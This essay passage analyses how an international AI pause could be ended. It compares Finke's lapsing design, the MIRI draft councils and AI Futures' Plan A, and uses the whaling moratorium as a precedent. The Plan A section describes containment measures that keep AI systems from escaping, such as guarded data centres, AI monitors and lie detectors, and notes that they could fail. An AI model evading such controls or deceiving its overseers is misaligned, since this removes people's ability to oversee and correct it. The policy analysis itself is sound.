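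A hostage is something of value that a state forfeits if it breaks its promise. Grossman and Hart mention the idea in a note on work by the economist Oliver Williamson, in which a hostage allows a penalty for a buyer who fails to take delivery. In the example above, a hostage worth 0.2 to A would hold A to B's preferred rule. The parties would need a holder who would neither seize the hostage without cause nor return it after a violation. Ideally, the hostage would be valuable to the giver but useless to the holder. Advanced chips stored in a third country would make a poor hostage, because the holder could use them and they would soon become outdated. Money in a foreign account would keep its value better, but a government that expected AI to make it far richer might willingly give up the money.

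Small steps reduce the temptation to cheat, because a state has less to gain from cheating just before a tenfold increase in the limit than just before its complete removal. But the size of the steps also affects the final result. Suppose the pause continues by default and each step becomes the new default. Two states, A and B, agree to move from 1, the full pause, to 0.9 and then to 0.8. B wants 0.8, so it refuses to go further. In a single negotiation, A might have obtained 0.6, because B would have accepted 0.6 to avoid a permanent pause.

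A state in A's position might therefore reject the small steps and demand a complete set of rules. The parties could make the steps acceptable to it by making them temporary, so that the limit returned to its original level unless they renewed the increase. B would then still have to bargain to avoid a permanent pause. For this to work, the parties would also have to withdraw the models companies had trained under the higher limit, and secure every copy, before the increase expired.

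## A pause that lapses after five years unless the parties agree

Finke's 2026 paper recommends leaving the resumption rules to a new organisation, which would have five years to propose rules that the parties will accept. If the parties accept none and do not agree on more time, the pause would end.

The advice applies to one scenario, in which Finke assumes weak enforcement and a compute limit of the kind Scher and colleagues propose. In this scenario, the NATO states and China have signed, so the two leading AI powers are members, but Russia, India, Japan and some other states are not. Finke also assumes that some state outside the agreement has a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

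### Four tests and seven kinds of condition

Finke grades the possible conditions for easing a pause on four tests: how accurately the condition tracks the danger, how easy it is to verify, how much sovereignty it leaves to each state, and whether earlier treaties offer a precedent. The first two aims often conflict.

| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
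| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| A global AI development project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| No condition at all | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Deference to a later specification | N/A | N/A | High | Medium |

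Only progress in preparedness gets a high grade for accuracy. Finke sketches several versions of it. One would require provably safe AI systems that could deliver a large share of the economic benefit of unrestricted ones. Another would require a capable model whose outputs researchers can fully explain from the concepts in its internal computation. A third would require every state to submit a report on how it would handle mass unemployment and international disruption. The report would be the easiest to check, but a government can file a plan without being able to carry it out. Finke doesn't recommend any one of these in particular or consider any of them sufficient alone.

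Scher and colleagues describe a global project that would replace competing companies with one jointly monitored effort. The project would still need rules for when to restrict its own work and when to proceed. If the treaty also required a particular state to take part before the pause could end, that state could keep the pause in force by staying out.

Finke's preferred method, deference to a later specification, leaves the conditions to a later body. It gets "N/A" for accuracy and verifiability, the two criteria that bear most directly on safety, because the conditions don't exist yet and the body might write an excellent test or a useless one. It gets a high grade for sovereignty for a similar reason, since states that have not yet accepted any conditions have given up very little control over them. If the body later proposed a preparedness test, the sovereignty grade would presumably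 fall to the "medium" that Finke gives such tests.

The recommendation also combines three rows of the table. It defers the conditions, sets a fixed time limit in case the parties can't agree on them, and allows withdrawal for extraordinary events. If the talks fail, only the time limit remains, and Finke grades its accuracy as low.

### From signature to expiry

The compute limit applies from the start. Finke takes the two-stage agreement from the Vienna Convention on ozone, which left binding limits for later, but reverses the order because AI is developing much faster than the ozone layer was thinning. In the paper's abstract, the parties create the organisation at the start of the five years, but in the conclusion they only have to create it at some point during that period. An organisation that took two years to set up would have three left to find an answer that no one in the field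 has found so far.

The organisation then proposes its conditions, which must address AI systems that escape human control, catastrophic misuse, and catastrophic effects on society. The parties thus settle the subjects in advance and leave the standards open, much as Hart and Moore would advise where the uncertainty is about the standards. Finke hopes that experience under the limit will help the organisation by showing how the restrictions affect safety research.

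If the parties accept the conditions, the agreement moves to its second stage, in which the restrictions remain until the conditions hold. If they have not accepted any conditions after five years, the pause ends unless they agree to extend it by two years.

New START, the 2010 nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, was similarly structured, with a ten-year term and one possible extension of up to five years. The two governments extended it in early 2021, shortly before it would have lapsed. Russia later suspended its participation, and the treaty expired in February 2026. A deadline can evidently lead rivals to a late agreement to continue, at least when continuing places little burden on either. To extend New START, the two governments only had to keep existing limits for a few more years, whereas Finke's parties would also have to accept new conditions for an uncertain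 length of time.

### Leaving on four months' notice

A party can leave before the five years are over, on four months' notice, if extraordinary events occur. Finke includes this right mainly because a state outside the agreement might develop frontier AI, and would omit it if none could. The phrase "extraordinary events" doesn't restrain parties very much. North Korea cited American hostility and a resolution of the International Atomic Energy Agency when it left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and many members still don't recognise its departure.

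Finke derived the four months from the time it takes to build a data centre. The link makes sense if the threat comes from an outsider that starts from nothing, since it has to build before it can train. A member that spots the construction early can give notice and be free of the limit by the time the data centre is ready. A much longer notice period would hold the member to the limit while the outsider trained.

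For comparison, Finke draws on the 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau studied in *Exit, No Exit* (2010). Among the treaties in Finke's own survey, the Biological Weapons Convention and New START require three months' notice of withdrawal, the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty six, and the Paris Agreement twelve. Four months is therefore fairly short, but not unusual for arms control.

Construction time is a poor guide if the rival already has the chips. Finke expects the use of existing AI systems to remain legal during the pause, so companies everywhere could keep building data centres to serve customers and later switch them to training. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how this affects a pause between two countries, one of them six months behind. In the model, computing power doubles every six months whether or not anyone is training larger systems. At the start of the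 pause, the follower would need 12 months of secret work to catch up with the halted leader. Two years later it would need only 5.74 months, because it would have far more chips. A fixed four-month notice period would use up a third of that time at the start and about 70 per cent after two years.

In Gan's main example, cooperation remains worthwhile for both countries only until month 18.9. After that, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than they gain from the pause. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to month 31.8, still well short of Finke's 60 months, and doubling it rules out cooperation from the start. Gan states that the inputs are illustrative, so the dates are not forecasts, but the same mechanism would operate under any pause that let computing power grow. An agreement that both sides found worthwhile when they signed could fail before the organisation finished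 its work.

### Who gains from the deadline

Suppose the organisation proposes reasonable conditions in the fourth year. A state that accepts them remains under the compute limit until they are met, which might take another decade, while one that refuses is free of the limit a year later, when the pause lapses. The deadline therefore strengthens whoever wants to resume soonest, just as a default of lapse gave the less cautious state exactly the rule it wanted in the earlier example.

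Finke requires the parties' consent because some signatories will worry about AI more than others, and if all of them must accept the conditions, the organisation cannot impose rules that are too lax or too strict. This would be true if the pause continued after a rejection. If the pause lapses instead, the veto protects only against rules that are too strict. A cautious government that rejects a proposal as too lax will soon have no conditions at all, which it would consider worse. The other parties know this, so they have no reason to fear its veto.

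The argument is stronger if the less cautious states also fear an unrestrained race. A government that wants to resume under mild rules may still prefer fairly strict rules to none, and will then bargain seriously before the deadline. Finke's design works only if every essential state has this fear in the fifth year, when the parties decide. A state that feared a race at signing may no longer fear one by then if its companies have found a better training method and expect to win.

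If the NATO states and China were members, more than thirty governments would hold a veto, and most of them have no leading AI company. Finke suggests that the treaty could instead name a smaller group whose agreement would be enough. This would stop a minor member from holding out for unrelated favours, but the group would still have to include the United States and China.

The two-year extension also needs agreement. The extension helps if the organisation is close to finishing and everyone wants to see the result. But a state that wants to resume can refuse it or demand something in exchange, just as it can with the conditions.

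Because the organisation only proposes, companies would gain little by capturing it. They could instead lobby one government with a veto, which would not have to argue for weaker conditions, only find fault with each proposal until the time ran out. The organisation would know that a strict proposal was likely to end the pause. Its staff might honestly conclude that weak conditions were better than none and write whatever the least cautious essential state would accept, in which case that state would have shaped the rules without using its veto.

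### Preparing for the expiry date

Developers who know the end date can use the pause to build data centres, collect training data and test new methods in runs small enough to be legal. When the limit lapses, they can combine all of this in one very large run.

At the growth rate Gan assumes, computing power would increase 1,024-fold in five years. In the model, research speed rises with the square root of the computing power a developer devotes to research, so the same AI models would allow research 32 times as fast as at the start. Chip production might slow if companies could not use the chips for larger training runs, but sales of existing AI services would still give them a reason to build more computing capacity.

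Inspectors can find chips more easily than they can find better training methods. Anthropic made this point about proposals to limit pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that developers could use the delay to find better ways to train.

OpenAI's recent history may offer a small example of such a burst. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. AI systems that speed up research are one possible cause. A commenter on the forum LessWrong suggests another in *gw's Shortform* (2026), which is that OpenAI had failed to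 scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary research and accumulated computing power within about six months. The commenter says others must rule out this explanation first, but does not claim to have shown that it is correct. If it is, an accidental two-year delay ended in a jump. Developers under a five-year pause would have longer to prepare and would know in advance when it would end.

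The parties could reduce the jump by having the limit rise in yearly steps after the fifth year instead of disappearing. They would then have written a resumption rule themselves, and it would apply whether or not the organisation had found a good one.

### How far a fixed limit drifts

The pause would also weaken before it ended, as training became more efficient. If efficiency triples each year, it rises by a factor of 243 in five years. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would then allow models that would have needed 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP on the day the pause began.

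The threefold rate goes back to 2024, when Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated that the computation needed for a given performance halves about every eight months. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a blog post from February 2026, lists two similar figures. Dario Amodei guessed about fourfold, and Gundlach and colleagues, in *The Price of Progress* (2025), estimated about threefold from the falling price of a given level of performance.

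The newest overall estimate is much higher. Anson Ho's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published by Epoch AI in February 2026, puts the gain at around tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent interval from twofold to fiftyfold. The figure covers all training, including the later stages in which a model learns to reason, which earlier estimates did not fully capture. Ho calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" and notes that estimates for pretraining alone range from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold.

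More recent small-scale experiments give a lower figure. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained models with the public methods and data of different years from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they made training about 44 times as efficient, a little less than a doubling each year. The experiments left out the later stages of training and everything companies keep secret.

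At the other extreme, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model falls. This may be the relevant rate for the early years of a strict pause. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is well below what the largest models use, so developers would at first be catching up with existing models.

| Yearly gain | Basis | Increase after 5 years | Increase after 7 years | Years until 10²⁴ FLOP does the work of 10²⁷ |
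|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9-fold | Patel and Han | 24 | 84 | 10.9 |
| 2-fold | Epoch AI, low end | 32 | 128 | 10.0 |
| 3-fold | 2024 estimate | 243 | 2,187 | 6.3 |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI, best guess | 100,000 | 10 million | 3.0 |
| 50-fold | Epoch AI, high end | 313 million | 781 billion | 1.8 |
| 60-fold | Catching up with existing models | 778 million | 2.8 trillion | 1.7 |

The largest numbers would hold only if those rates lasted, which is unlikely. Even so, under the best guess of tenfold a year, three years into a pause with a fixed limit, developers could stay within the limit and match a model that took 10²⁷ FLOP to train at signing. The organisation's deadline would still be two years away.

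A fixed limit might become less restrictive more slowly than the general trend suggests, because some methods help more in larger runs. Epoch AI cites experiments in which the transformer, the design behind current language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Part of the measured progress may therefore come from companies using more computation, which the pause would prevent. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses that the effect is small when AI companies measure their own progress, since they probably measure it every few months. Ho also points out that capabilities improved over the preceding year without much growth in training computation, probably because of better data.

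Developers can also use a large model to train a smaller one, a technique called distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of the original model's capabilities with about 3 per cent of its training computation. A treaty that limited only new training runs would still let companies distil models they had trained before the pause.

The parties could lower the limit to cancel the drift. At tenfold a year, they would have to cut it from 10²⁴ to 10¹⁹ FLOP over five years just to hold capabilities where they were. A run of 10¹⁹ FLOP is as large as the largest in Patel and Han's experiment, and one advanced AI chip can complete it in less than a day. Inspectors who can watch large data centres can't watch everyone who owns a chip. The parties would need some other restriction well before the limit fell that far, and an organisation that only proposes conditions for resumption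 could not impose it.

One alternative is to limit pretraining loss, which falls when methods improve as well as when developers use more computation. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed loss as a shared measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Companies would stop at agreed levels of loss until they reach a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring their models, according to Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes an employee of the evaluation group METR who doubts that loss is exactly the right measure but thinks it is much better than computation alone, because so much of the acceleration seems to come from efficiency.

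The capability allowed under a limit on pretraining loss would also drift upward, since the limit doesn't cover later training. Lorica gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that, among models published for anyone to run, capability at a constant loss has risen about half as fast as capability at the frontier. The trend might differ at the leading companies, especially if a limit on loss led them to put all their effort into later training.

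Finke also considers defining the restriction by what a model can do, such as copying itself without help or performing a large share of today's intellectual work. An accurate limit of this kind would not drift, and Finke thinks it might not need conditions for easing it, because it would forbid only what was dangerous. But tests of these abilities can be manipulated, and states would disagree about which abilities were valuable enough to permit. Finke prefers a compute limit with resumption rules because inspectors can at least verify the limit.

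## Standing councils that decide when to ease the limit

Two draft pause agreements from MIRI have no end date and let a standing council ease the compute limit whenever its members agree to. If the council decides nothing, the pause continues, whereas under Finke's plan it would lapse after five years. Plan A, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, also relies on a standing arrangement between the United States and China, but in it the two countries raise their limit on a rough timetable that ends around 2040.

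The two MIRI drafts share most of their articles, including the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* went online in September 2025 to accompany the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Scher and colleagues published their agreement that November. Both combine a political council with a technical body under a Director-General, but they give control of the limit to different states.

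| | September 2025 treaty | November 2025 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Council | 15 members | The United States and China at first |
| Raising the compute limit | Majority of members present and voting | Both governments |
| Exempting an activity from the limit | Two-thirds of the council | The technical body, unless a council member vetoes it |
| Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Go ahead if the agency does not respond within 30 days | Need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors |
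| Emergency changes to the limit | Last 30 days, then need a majority | Last 30 days, then need both governments |
| Amending the treaty | Every party | The council, by consensus |

### Six votes out of fifteen

The September council has 15 members. Five are the permanent members of the United Nations Security Council, and the other ten are states elected for two-year terms. No member has a veto. To raise the compute limit, the Director-General proposes a new figure, and the council votes on it if it can't reach consensus within 24 hours.

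The council has 15 members and decides by a majority of those voting. A proposal needs eight votes if all 15 vote. But only two-thirds of the members, or ten, must be present, so six votes can be enough, and fewer if some of those present abstain. A boycott can stop a vote only if at least six members join it. If only the five permanent members boycotted, the other ten would still form a quorum, and six elected states could raise the limit for every party.

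Exempting a single activity, such as medical technology, from the limit requires a two-thirds majority, but a smaller majority could raise the limit for everyone.

The council could not lift the treaty's ban on superintelligence, because that would take an amendment, which any party can block. But it could raise the limit so far that the ban would have little effect. Under the September treaty, parties assume that developers who break the limits without authorisation are aiming at superintelligence. Parties would not assume this of developers who stayed within a much higher limit.

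Majority voting prevents any one state from blocking decisions. But the United States and China could then be outvoted on the technology in which they lead, so they would have little reason to join. If they did join, either could probably end the pause by leaving.

### Two votes out of two

Scher and colleagues say their council reflects who has power over AI, and that an agreement is easier to change when fewer states have to consent. Other parties can recommend amendments, but the council need not adopt them. If the American and Chinese governments agree, they can rewrite the treaty for every party. This solves the problem that, under general treaty law, an amendment does not bind a state that rejects it.

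Either government can also keep the limit at 10²⁴ FLOP by objecting to any increase. But the technical body can exempt activities the Director-General considers safe, and these exemptions stand unless a council member vetoes them. Exemptions would probably become the usual way to ease the pause, because neither government would have to vote for them.

The rule on medium-sized training runs gives each government further leverage. Either government's inspectors could refuse to approve the other's runs until the other gave way on an unrelated matter. This is the hold-up problem again, though it would be smaller under the September treaty, where a run counts as approved if the agency doesn't respond.

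Requiring both great powers to agree may not be stricter than a majority vote. Suppose each member independently has the same chance of voting to raise the limit.

| Chance that a member votes for the increase | Two members, both needed | Fifteen members, eight needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 25% | 50% |
| 80% | 64% | 99.6% |

If the evidence for an increase were weak and had a 20 per cent chance of persuading each member, the two-member council would be about ten times as likely as the larger one to approve the increase. If the evidence were strong, the larger council would be more likely to act on it.

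In practice, the votes would not be independent. Allies vote together, and all the members of a large council would rely on the same technical staff, so 15 votes might represent only two or three separate judgments. The American and Chinese governments have separate intelligence services and a motive to doubt each other, and the November agreement supports their independent efforts to verify compliance, so their two judgments might be worth more than the table suggests.

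### Thirty days without council approval

Under both drafts, the Director-General can change the compute limit immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lasts 30 days and then needs the council's approval. The clearest reason to use this power is to lower the limit after researchers find a more efficient way to train models, but the Director-General could also raise it so that members could respond to a breakthrough outside the agreement.

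Thirty days is long enough for a very large training run. Both drafts measure computing capacity in H100s, a widely used AI chip from Nvidia. A cluster of 100,000 H100s running at half its rated speed could reach the limit of 10²⁴ operations in under six hours. In 30 days it could perform about 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations, or 130 times the limit. The new model would still exist after the old limit returned.

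An emergency reduction also ends after 30 days unless the council approves it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer design cut the computation needed for training by a factor of 7.2. After another discovery of that size, the Director-General would have to lower the limit to about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP to hold capabilities where they were. Under the November agreement, either government could end that reduction a month later by withholding its approval, and the limit would return to the number in the treaty even though that number would now allow more dangerous models.

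Both drafts also restrict research on AI algorithms, to make such discoveries less likely. Neither draft settles whether the Director-General may issue a new emergency change when the first one expires.

### No end date and a costly exit

Both agreements are of unlimited duration. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short, so they want an agreement that permits a halt of decades, even if leaders later decide that they need less. They suggest, tentatively, that the conditions for lifting the restrictions could include:

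- a strong field of alignment research (research on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), with a record of solving problems over several years
- an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous systems
- a globally monitored AI project that proceeds with due caution

Leaders might add conditions on unemployment, the concentration of power and international stability. The articles of the agreement contain none of these conditions. The technical body tests models that developers train within the limit, and the results inform changes to the limit. But the council is free to decide what result would justify an increase.

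A record of solving alignment problems would also be hard to interpret. Researchers would mostly build that record on models within the limit during the pause, but Scher and colleagues expect much harder problems to appear only in more capable systems. The agreement allows exemptions for safety evaluations, which could include larger training runs. The council would have to permit a few of these runs to get better evidence about the danger of resuming.

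A state can leave if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, but it must give 12 months' notice, compared with four in Finke's plan. During the notice period, the state must give up its advanced chip-making equipment and every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. It can move them abroad under arrangements the council approves, or make them permanently unusable. If there is credible evidence afterwards that the state is working towards superintelligence, the other parties may respond with sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military force. These terms were already in the September treaty.

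If a leaving state obeyed the clause, it would end up with less AI than if it had stayed. The council would then be the only real way out of the pause, and a state could not win concessions by threatening to leave and resume. But a great power that had decided to build superintelligence would be unlikely to dismantle its data centres first. Under the November agreement, it would also keep its council vote during its year of notice, so it could block the arrangements for its own chips. The clause's effect therefore depends mostly on how credible the other side's threat to enforce it is.

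### Shut-off switches

In their notes on withdrawal, Scher and colleagues describe stronger measures that they leave out of the draft. American and Chinese officials could agree to install switches in their large clusters that would let either government permanently shut down the other's chips. The parties could also require hardware locks in all new AI chips, so that a chip would work only while several governments kept renewing its licence. Or they could move important data centres to third countries, which could seize or destroy them if the owner left the agreement.

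A shut-off switch would secure the agreement better than storing chips in a third country, because China could use the switch to destroy American chips but not to run them. The owner could keep using its chips until it broke the agreement. The state most tempted to leave is the one whose companies have pulled ahead, and the switch would make that state lose more by leaving.

A switch has no effect until a government decides to use it, and destroying a rival's data centres might start a war. A licence expires by itself, so a government can punish a violation by doing nothing. That makes the threat more believable but the licence easier to abuse, because either government could refuse to renew the other's licences until its rival accepted a particular rule for raising the limit.

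Both devices would work only on chips the parties had declared. They would not stop a secret cluster, or a model that a state had already trained and copied. A government that feared its rival or hackers could attack through the switches would have a new reason to hide some chips. Current chips have limited security features, so engineers would have to develop reliable switches before the parties could depend on them.

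### Plan A raises the ceiling in steps

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project called for governments to delay superintelligence until 2040 (Axios, *First look*, 2026). Its *AI 2040* presents this plan, called Plan A, as a recommendation, not a prediction. It tells a story in which superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments had not intervened.

Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the Plan A scenario but is not listed as an author, summarises it in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, track down an estimated 98.5 per cent of existing ones, and move these to data centres that both sides can audit. From the early 2030s, companies train more capable models under a shared ceiling, which both countries raise at the same time and by the same amount. The ceiling applies to what models can do, whereas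 MIRI's limit applies to the computation used to train them.

In the story, the two countries stop advancing AI in the mid-2030s, when it reaches the level of the most capable humans. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on the forum LessWrong, dates this near-total pause to about 2035. Very large numbers of these AI systems then work on alignment. Around 2040, once people are very certain that the systems are aligned, governments give them final control over things like nuclear weapons, while humans continue to make policy. Superintelligence follows soon afterwards. Alexander adds that if the AI systems wanted until 2100 to be sure it was safe, people should give them that long. The final decision about resuming would then depend on the AI systems' judgment.

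### Who would decide under Plan A

Under Plan A, the American and Chinese governments decide together when to raise the ceiling, so each in effect has a veto. Alexander describes no formal vote between them, and at one point in the scenario their presidents discuss capability limits by telephone. Alexander calls the other countries "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers", who follow the rules in return for access to the AI systems, data centres on their territory and a share of the wealth. If nobody solves alignment, the pause can continue indefinitely, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

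The evidence the councils rely on changes over time. Until the pause, the main argument for safety is that the AI systems cannot escape. The systems run in guarded data centres with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades. AI systems from other companies and countries watch them, and testers constantly try to break the security. Alexander says none of this would hold a superintelligence, so going further requires evidence that the systems can be trusted. In the scenario, researchers have reliable lie detectors for AI by 2037 and treat alignment as a science by 2038.

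Most of that later evidence would come from AI systems. Governments would have the right to decide, but the systems they were judging would do most of the research, which is an extreme case of Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority. The lie detectors would help if a system knowingly deceived people. The LessWrong reviewer gives them about a 70 per cent chance of becoming reliable in time, but worries about systems that mistakenly believe they are aligned, which could pass even a perfect lie detector.

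The people in charge could also fail despite having good evidence. A reader's comment on *AI 2040* points to the scenario's Appendix L, which shows that officials can explain such evidence away. *What Plan A Cannot Verify*, a response by the same reader, considers a standard of conduct for the decision-makers. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the *AI 2040* project, does not expect people to solve these problems in time.

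A breakdown during the pause would be dangerous because the parties would have so much computing power. The scenario limits growth in the production of chips and robots to fourfold a year, which still allows a 1,024-fold increase over five years. *Plan A by AI 2040* quotes the concern that a race after a breakdown would be much faster than if nobody had tried Plan A. The reviewer replies that researchers would by then know more about alignment, which might matter more than the speed. To discourage either side from breaking the deal, the plan relies partly on each side's ability to destroy the other's computing capacity.

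Scher and colleagues reject relying on AI systems to solve alignment, because early systems might be unable to do it quickly and more capable ones might be dangerous before they had finished. MIRI would therefore stop well below the level at which AI can automate AI research. If its agreement collapsed, the parties would be further from superintelligence than if Plan A collapsed in 2037. Stopping there would also leave the council with less evidence about the systems it was eventually supposed to permit.

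### Whether MIRI's agreement has an exit plan

MIRI's May 2026 *Summary* of the November agreement describes steps for entering the agreement but none for easing its limits. The United States and China would first jointly promise not to use AI for purposes such as attacking critical infrastructure, then share information and test verification methods, and then accept binding limits. The steps end with the agreement in force, which would give the world "breathing room" to become more resilient and research how to design superhuman AI safely.

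The agreement does contain a procedure for easing the limit. The technical body tests new models, the Director-General can propose a higher limit, and the council can amend any article by consensus. A conference reviews the whole agreement every three years. Scher and colleagues could hardly have written precise criteria, because nobody knows what would make superintelligence safe, but their list at least shows what they would look for.

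The council has no duty to consider raising the limit or to explain a refusal, and the conference can discuss the limit but cannot change it. The agreement therefore lets the council raise the limit but includes no plan for getting to that point, and a government that opposed resumption would never have to state what evidence would change its mind. The parties could correct this, even without knowing the right criteria, by requiring the council to vote at each review and requiring every member that votes against an increase to publish what further evidence it wants.

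The same question came up over Plan S, a nearly complete pause of unspecified length that the AI Futures Project offers as an alternative to Plan A. In the discussion under the project's *AI 2040*, one author called Plan S a serious proposal that might even be better than Plan A, but acknowledged leaving its story without a definite outcome.

A commenter there wanted to use the extra time to increase human intelligence and then leave the decision about AI to "smarter and wiser future people". The author replied that raising intelligence across the whole population would almost certainly take more than 30 years and very likely more than 60. Under this plan, the later body would be people not yet born.

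### The case that the pause would become permanent

In a 2023 essay, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that an AI pause could become indefinite, and that campaigning for a pause without a clear end made this more likely. Governments have tended either to lift moratoria on technologies quickly or to turn them into lasting bans. Barnett thought an indefinite pause would be much worse than a brief one.

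MIRI's November agreement gives this argument some support. If the United States and China each had an even chance of approving an increase at every three-yearly review, they would take an average of 12 years to approve one. The council can admit new members, and each would get a veto. With five members and the same odds, the average wait would be 96 years. Governments that learned from each other would agree sooner, but governments that withheld consent to win concessions could take longer.

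The pause would also change who took part in the debate. Researchers would move to other fields, and the companies that wanted to resume would shrink or find other business. Inspectors' jobs, meanwhile, would depend on the restrictions. In Plan S, working on advanced AI becomes as taboo among computer scientists as human cloning is among biologists. After 20 years, few people might have both the knowledge and the standing to argue that resuming was safe.

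Delay does harm even if the pause works. Alexander points out that the danger from AI falls as alignment research progresses, while the accumulated risk of nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other disasters that AI might prevent keeps rising. Waiting eventually becomes more dangerous than proceeding, and Alexander expects this to happen after decades rather than centuries. In a 2026 paper on the best timing for superintelligence, the philosopher Nick Bostrom focuses on people alive today. Bostrom argues that for them, building it is like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease.

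The case for prolonging a pause depends on the death rate, the risk from superintelligence and how quickly research reduces that risk. About 0.76 per cent of the world's population dies each year. Suppose that superintelligence would prevent all those deaths if it went well and kill everyone if it went badly, and that each year of research removed a tenth of the remaining risk. For people now alive, waiting another year would then be worthwhile as long as the risk was above about 7 per cent. A risk that began at 10 per cent would fall below that level after four years, and one that began at 50 per cent would do so after 19.

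If research removed only a fiftieth of the risk each year, waiting would be worthwhile only if the risk were above about 28 per cent, so a 10 per cent risk would not justify any pause. A pause that also slows safety research is therefore much harder to defend on these terms. Counting future generations could justify a much longer wait, because extinction would then destroy far more than the lives of people now alive.

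### Why a premature restart is worse

Supporters of a long pause reply that easing the limit too early is harder to correct than easing it too late. A council that has waited too long can raise the limit at its next meeting. If it raises the limit too early, companies may train a model that nobody can control, or that others can steal and copy. Scher and colleagues want to stop before anyone trains such a model, because once one exists, governments would have to control how people use AI as well as how they train it, which would require much more intrusive monitoring.

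This is a good reason to continue the pause when the council is unsure, but it doesn't make waiting fully reversible. People who died in the meantime would not benefit from a later decision to ease the limit, and a council with entrenched vetoes might not make that decision. The reply applies more strongly to a large increase in the limit than to a small one that would mainly produce evidence, especially if the developers kept the new models in secure facilities.

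The pause might also collapse before it could become permanent, which Alexander considers the greatest risk of going too slowly. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage if it hid 1.5 per cent of its chips, so a 50-year pause would give a country that cheated ample time. Meanwhile, better chips and algorithms would let smaller organisations carry out dangerous training. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if algorithms kept improving at their past rate, and are unsure whether anyone could monitor those computers.

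AI development may then resume without anyone having decided that it is safe. *We're Not Ready*, an essay on pausing AI, warns that a partial pause could be ended by new methods that the rules do not cover, or by protective measures that look attractive but are insufficient. Scher and colleagues foresee a harder choice, in which leaders must weigh the risk that a secret project will build superintelligence against the risk of ending the agreement and building it themselves. A council in that position would decide mainly on the basis of intelligence about its rivals, and might have only weeks to do so.

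## The whaling moratorium: rules written and never put into force

The International Whaling Commission, through which governments regulate whaling, voted in 1982 to pause commercial whaling and to consider new catch limits by 1990. Its scientists then developed a method for setting safe limits, which the Commission accepted in 1994. The Commission has never used the method to reopen a commercial hunt, and the pause is still in force. Barnett's fear that an AI pause could become indefinite therefore has a precedent, though many governments welcome the continued pause on whaling.

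Under Finke's plan, states would have to set up a new organisation before anyone could write resumption rules. By 1982 the Commission already had a secretariat, a committee of whale scientists and a voting procedure, so its members left only the rules for later.

### A promise to consider new limits

The Commission works under a 1946 convention, whose binding regulations are in an annex called the Schedule. The 1982 decision added paragraph 10(e) to the Schedule, as printed in the International Whaling Commission's *Amendments to the Schedule of the International Convention*. Under it, commercial catch limits for every stock (the whales of one species in one area) "shall be zero" from the 1985/86 season. The Commission must keep this under review, using the best scientific advice. By 1990 at the latest, it had to assess the decision's effect on the stocks, and then consider changing the paragraph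 and setting "other catch limits".

The members set a date for considering new catch limits but no test for adopting them. If they deadlocked, the limit would stay at zero by default.

The US House Committee on Foreign Affairs' *Review of the 34th International Whaling Commission Meeting* (1982) explains that opponents of whaling preferred zero limits to a declared moratorium because the whaling countries would then need three quarters of the votes for each stock they wanted to hunt again. The Netherlands had proposed a ten-year pause but withdrew the idea. Under that proposal, the whaling countries could have ended the pause by blocking its renewal.

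A dispute over minke whales at the same meeting shows how much the default mattered. For the north-east Atlantic stock, members voted 14 to 5 for a limit of 1,606 whales and then 10 to 4 for a limit of 1,690. Neither proposal won the required three-quarters majority, so the stock had no limit for the coming year, although Norway promised to follow the scientists' advice. Once paragraph 10(e) took effect, the same failure to agree would mean that nobody could hunt.

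### Whom the promise persuaded

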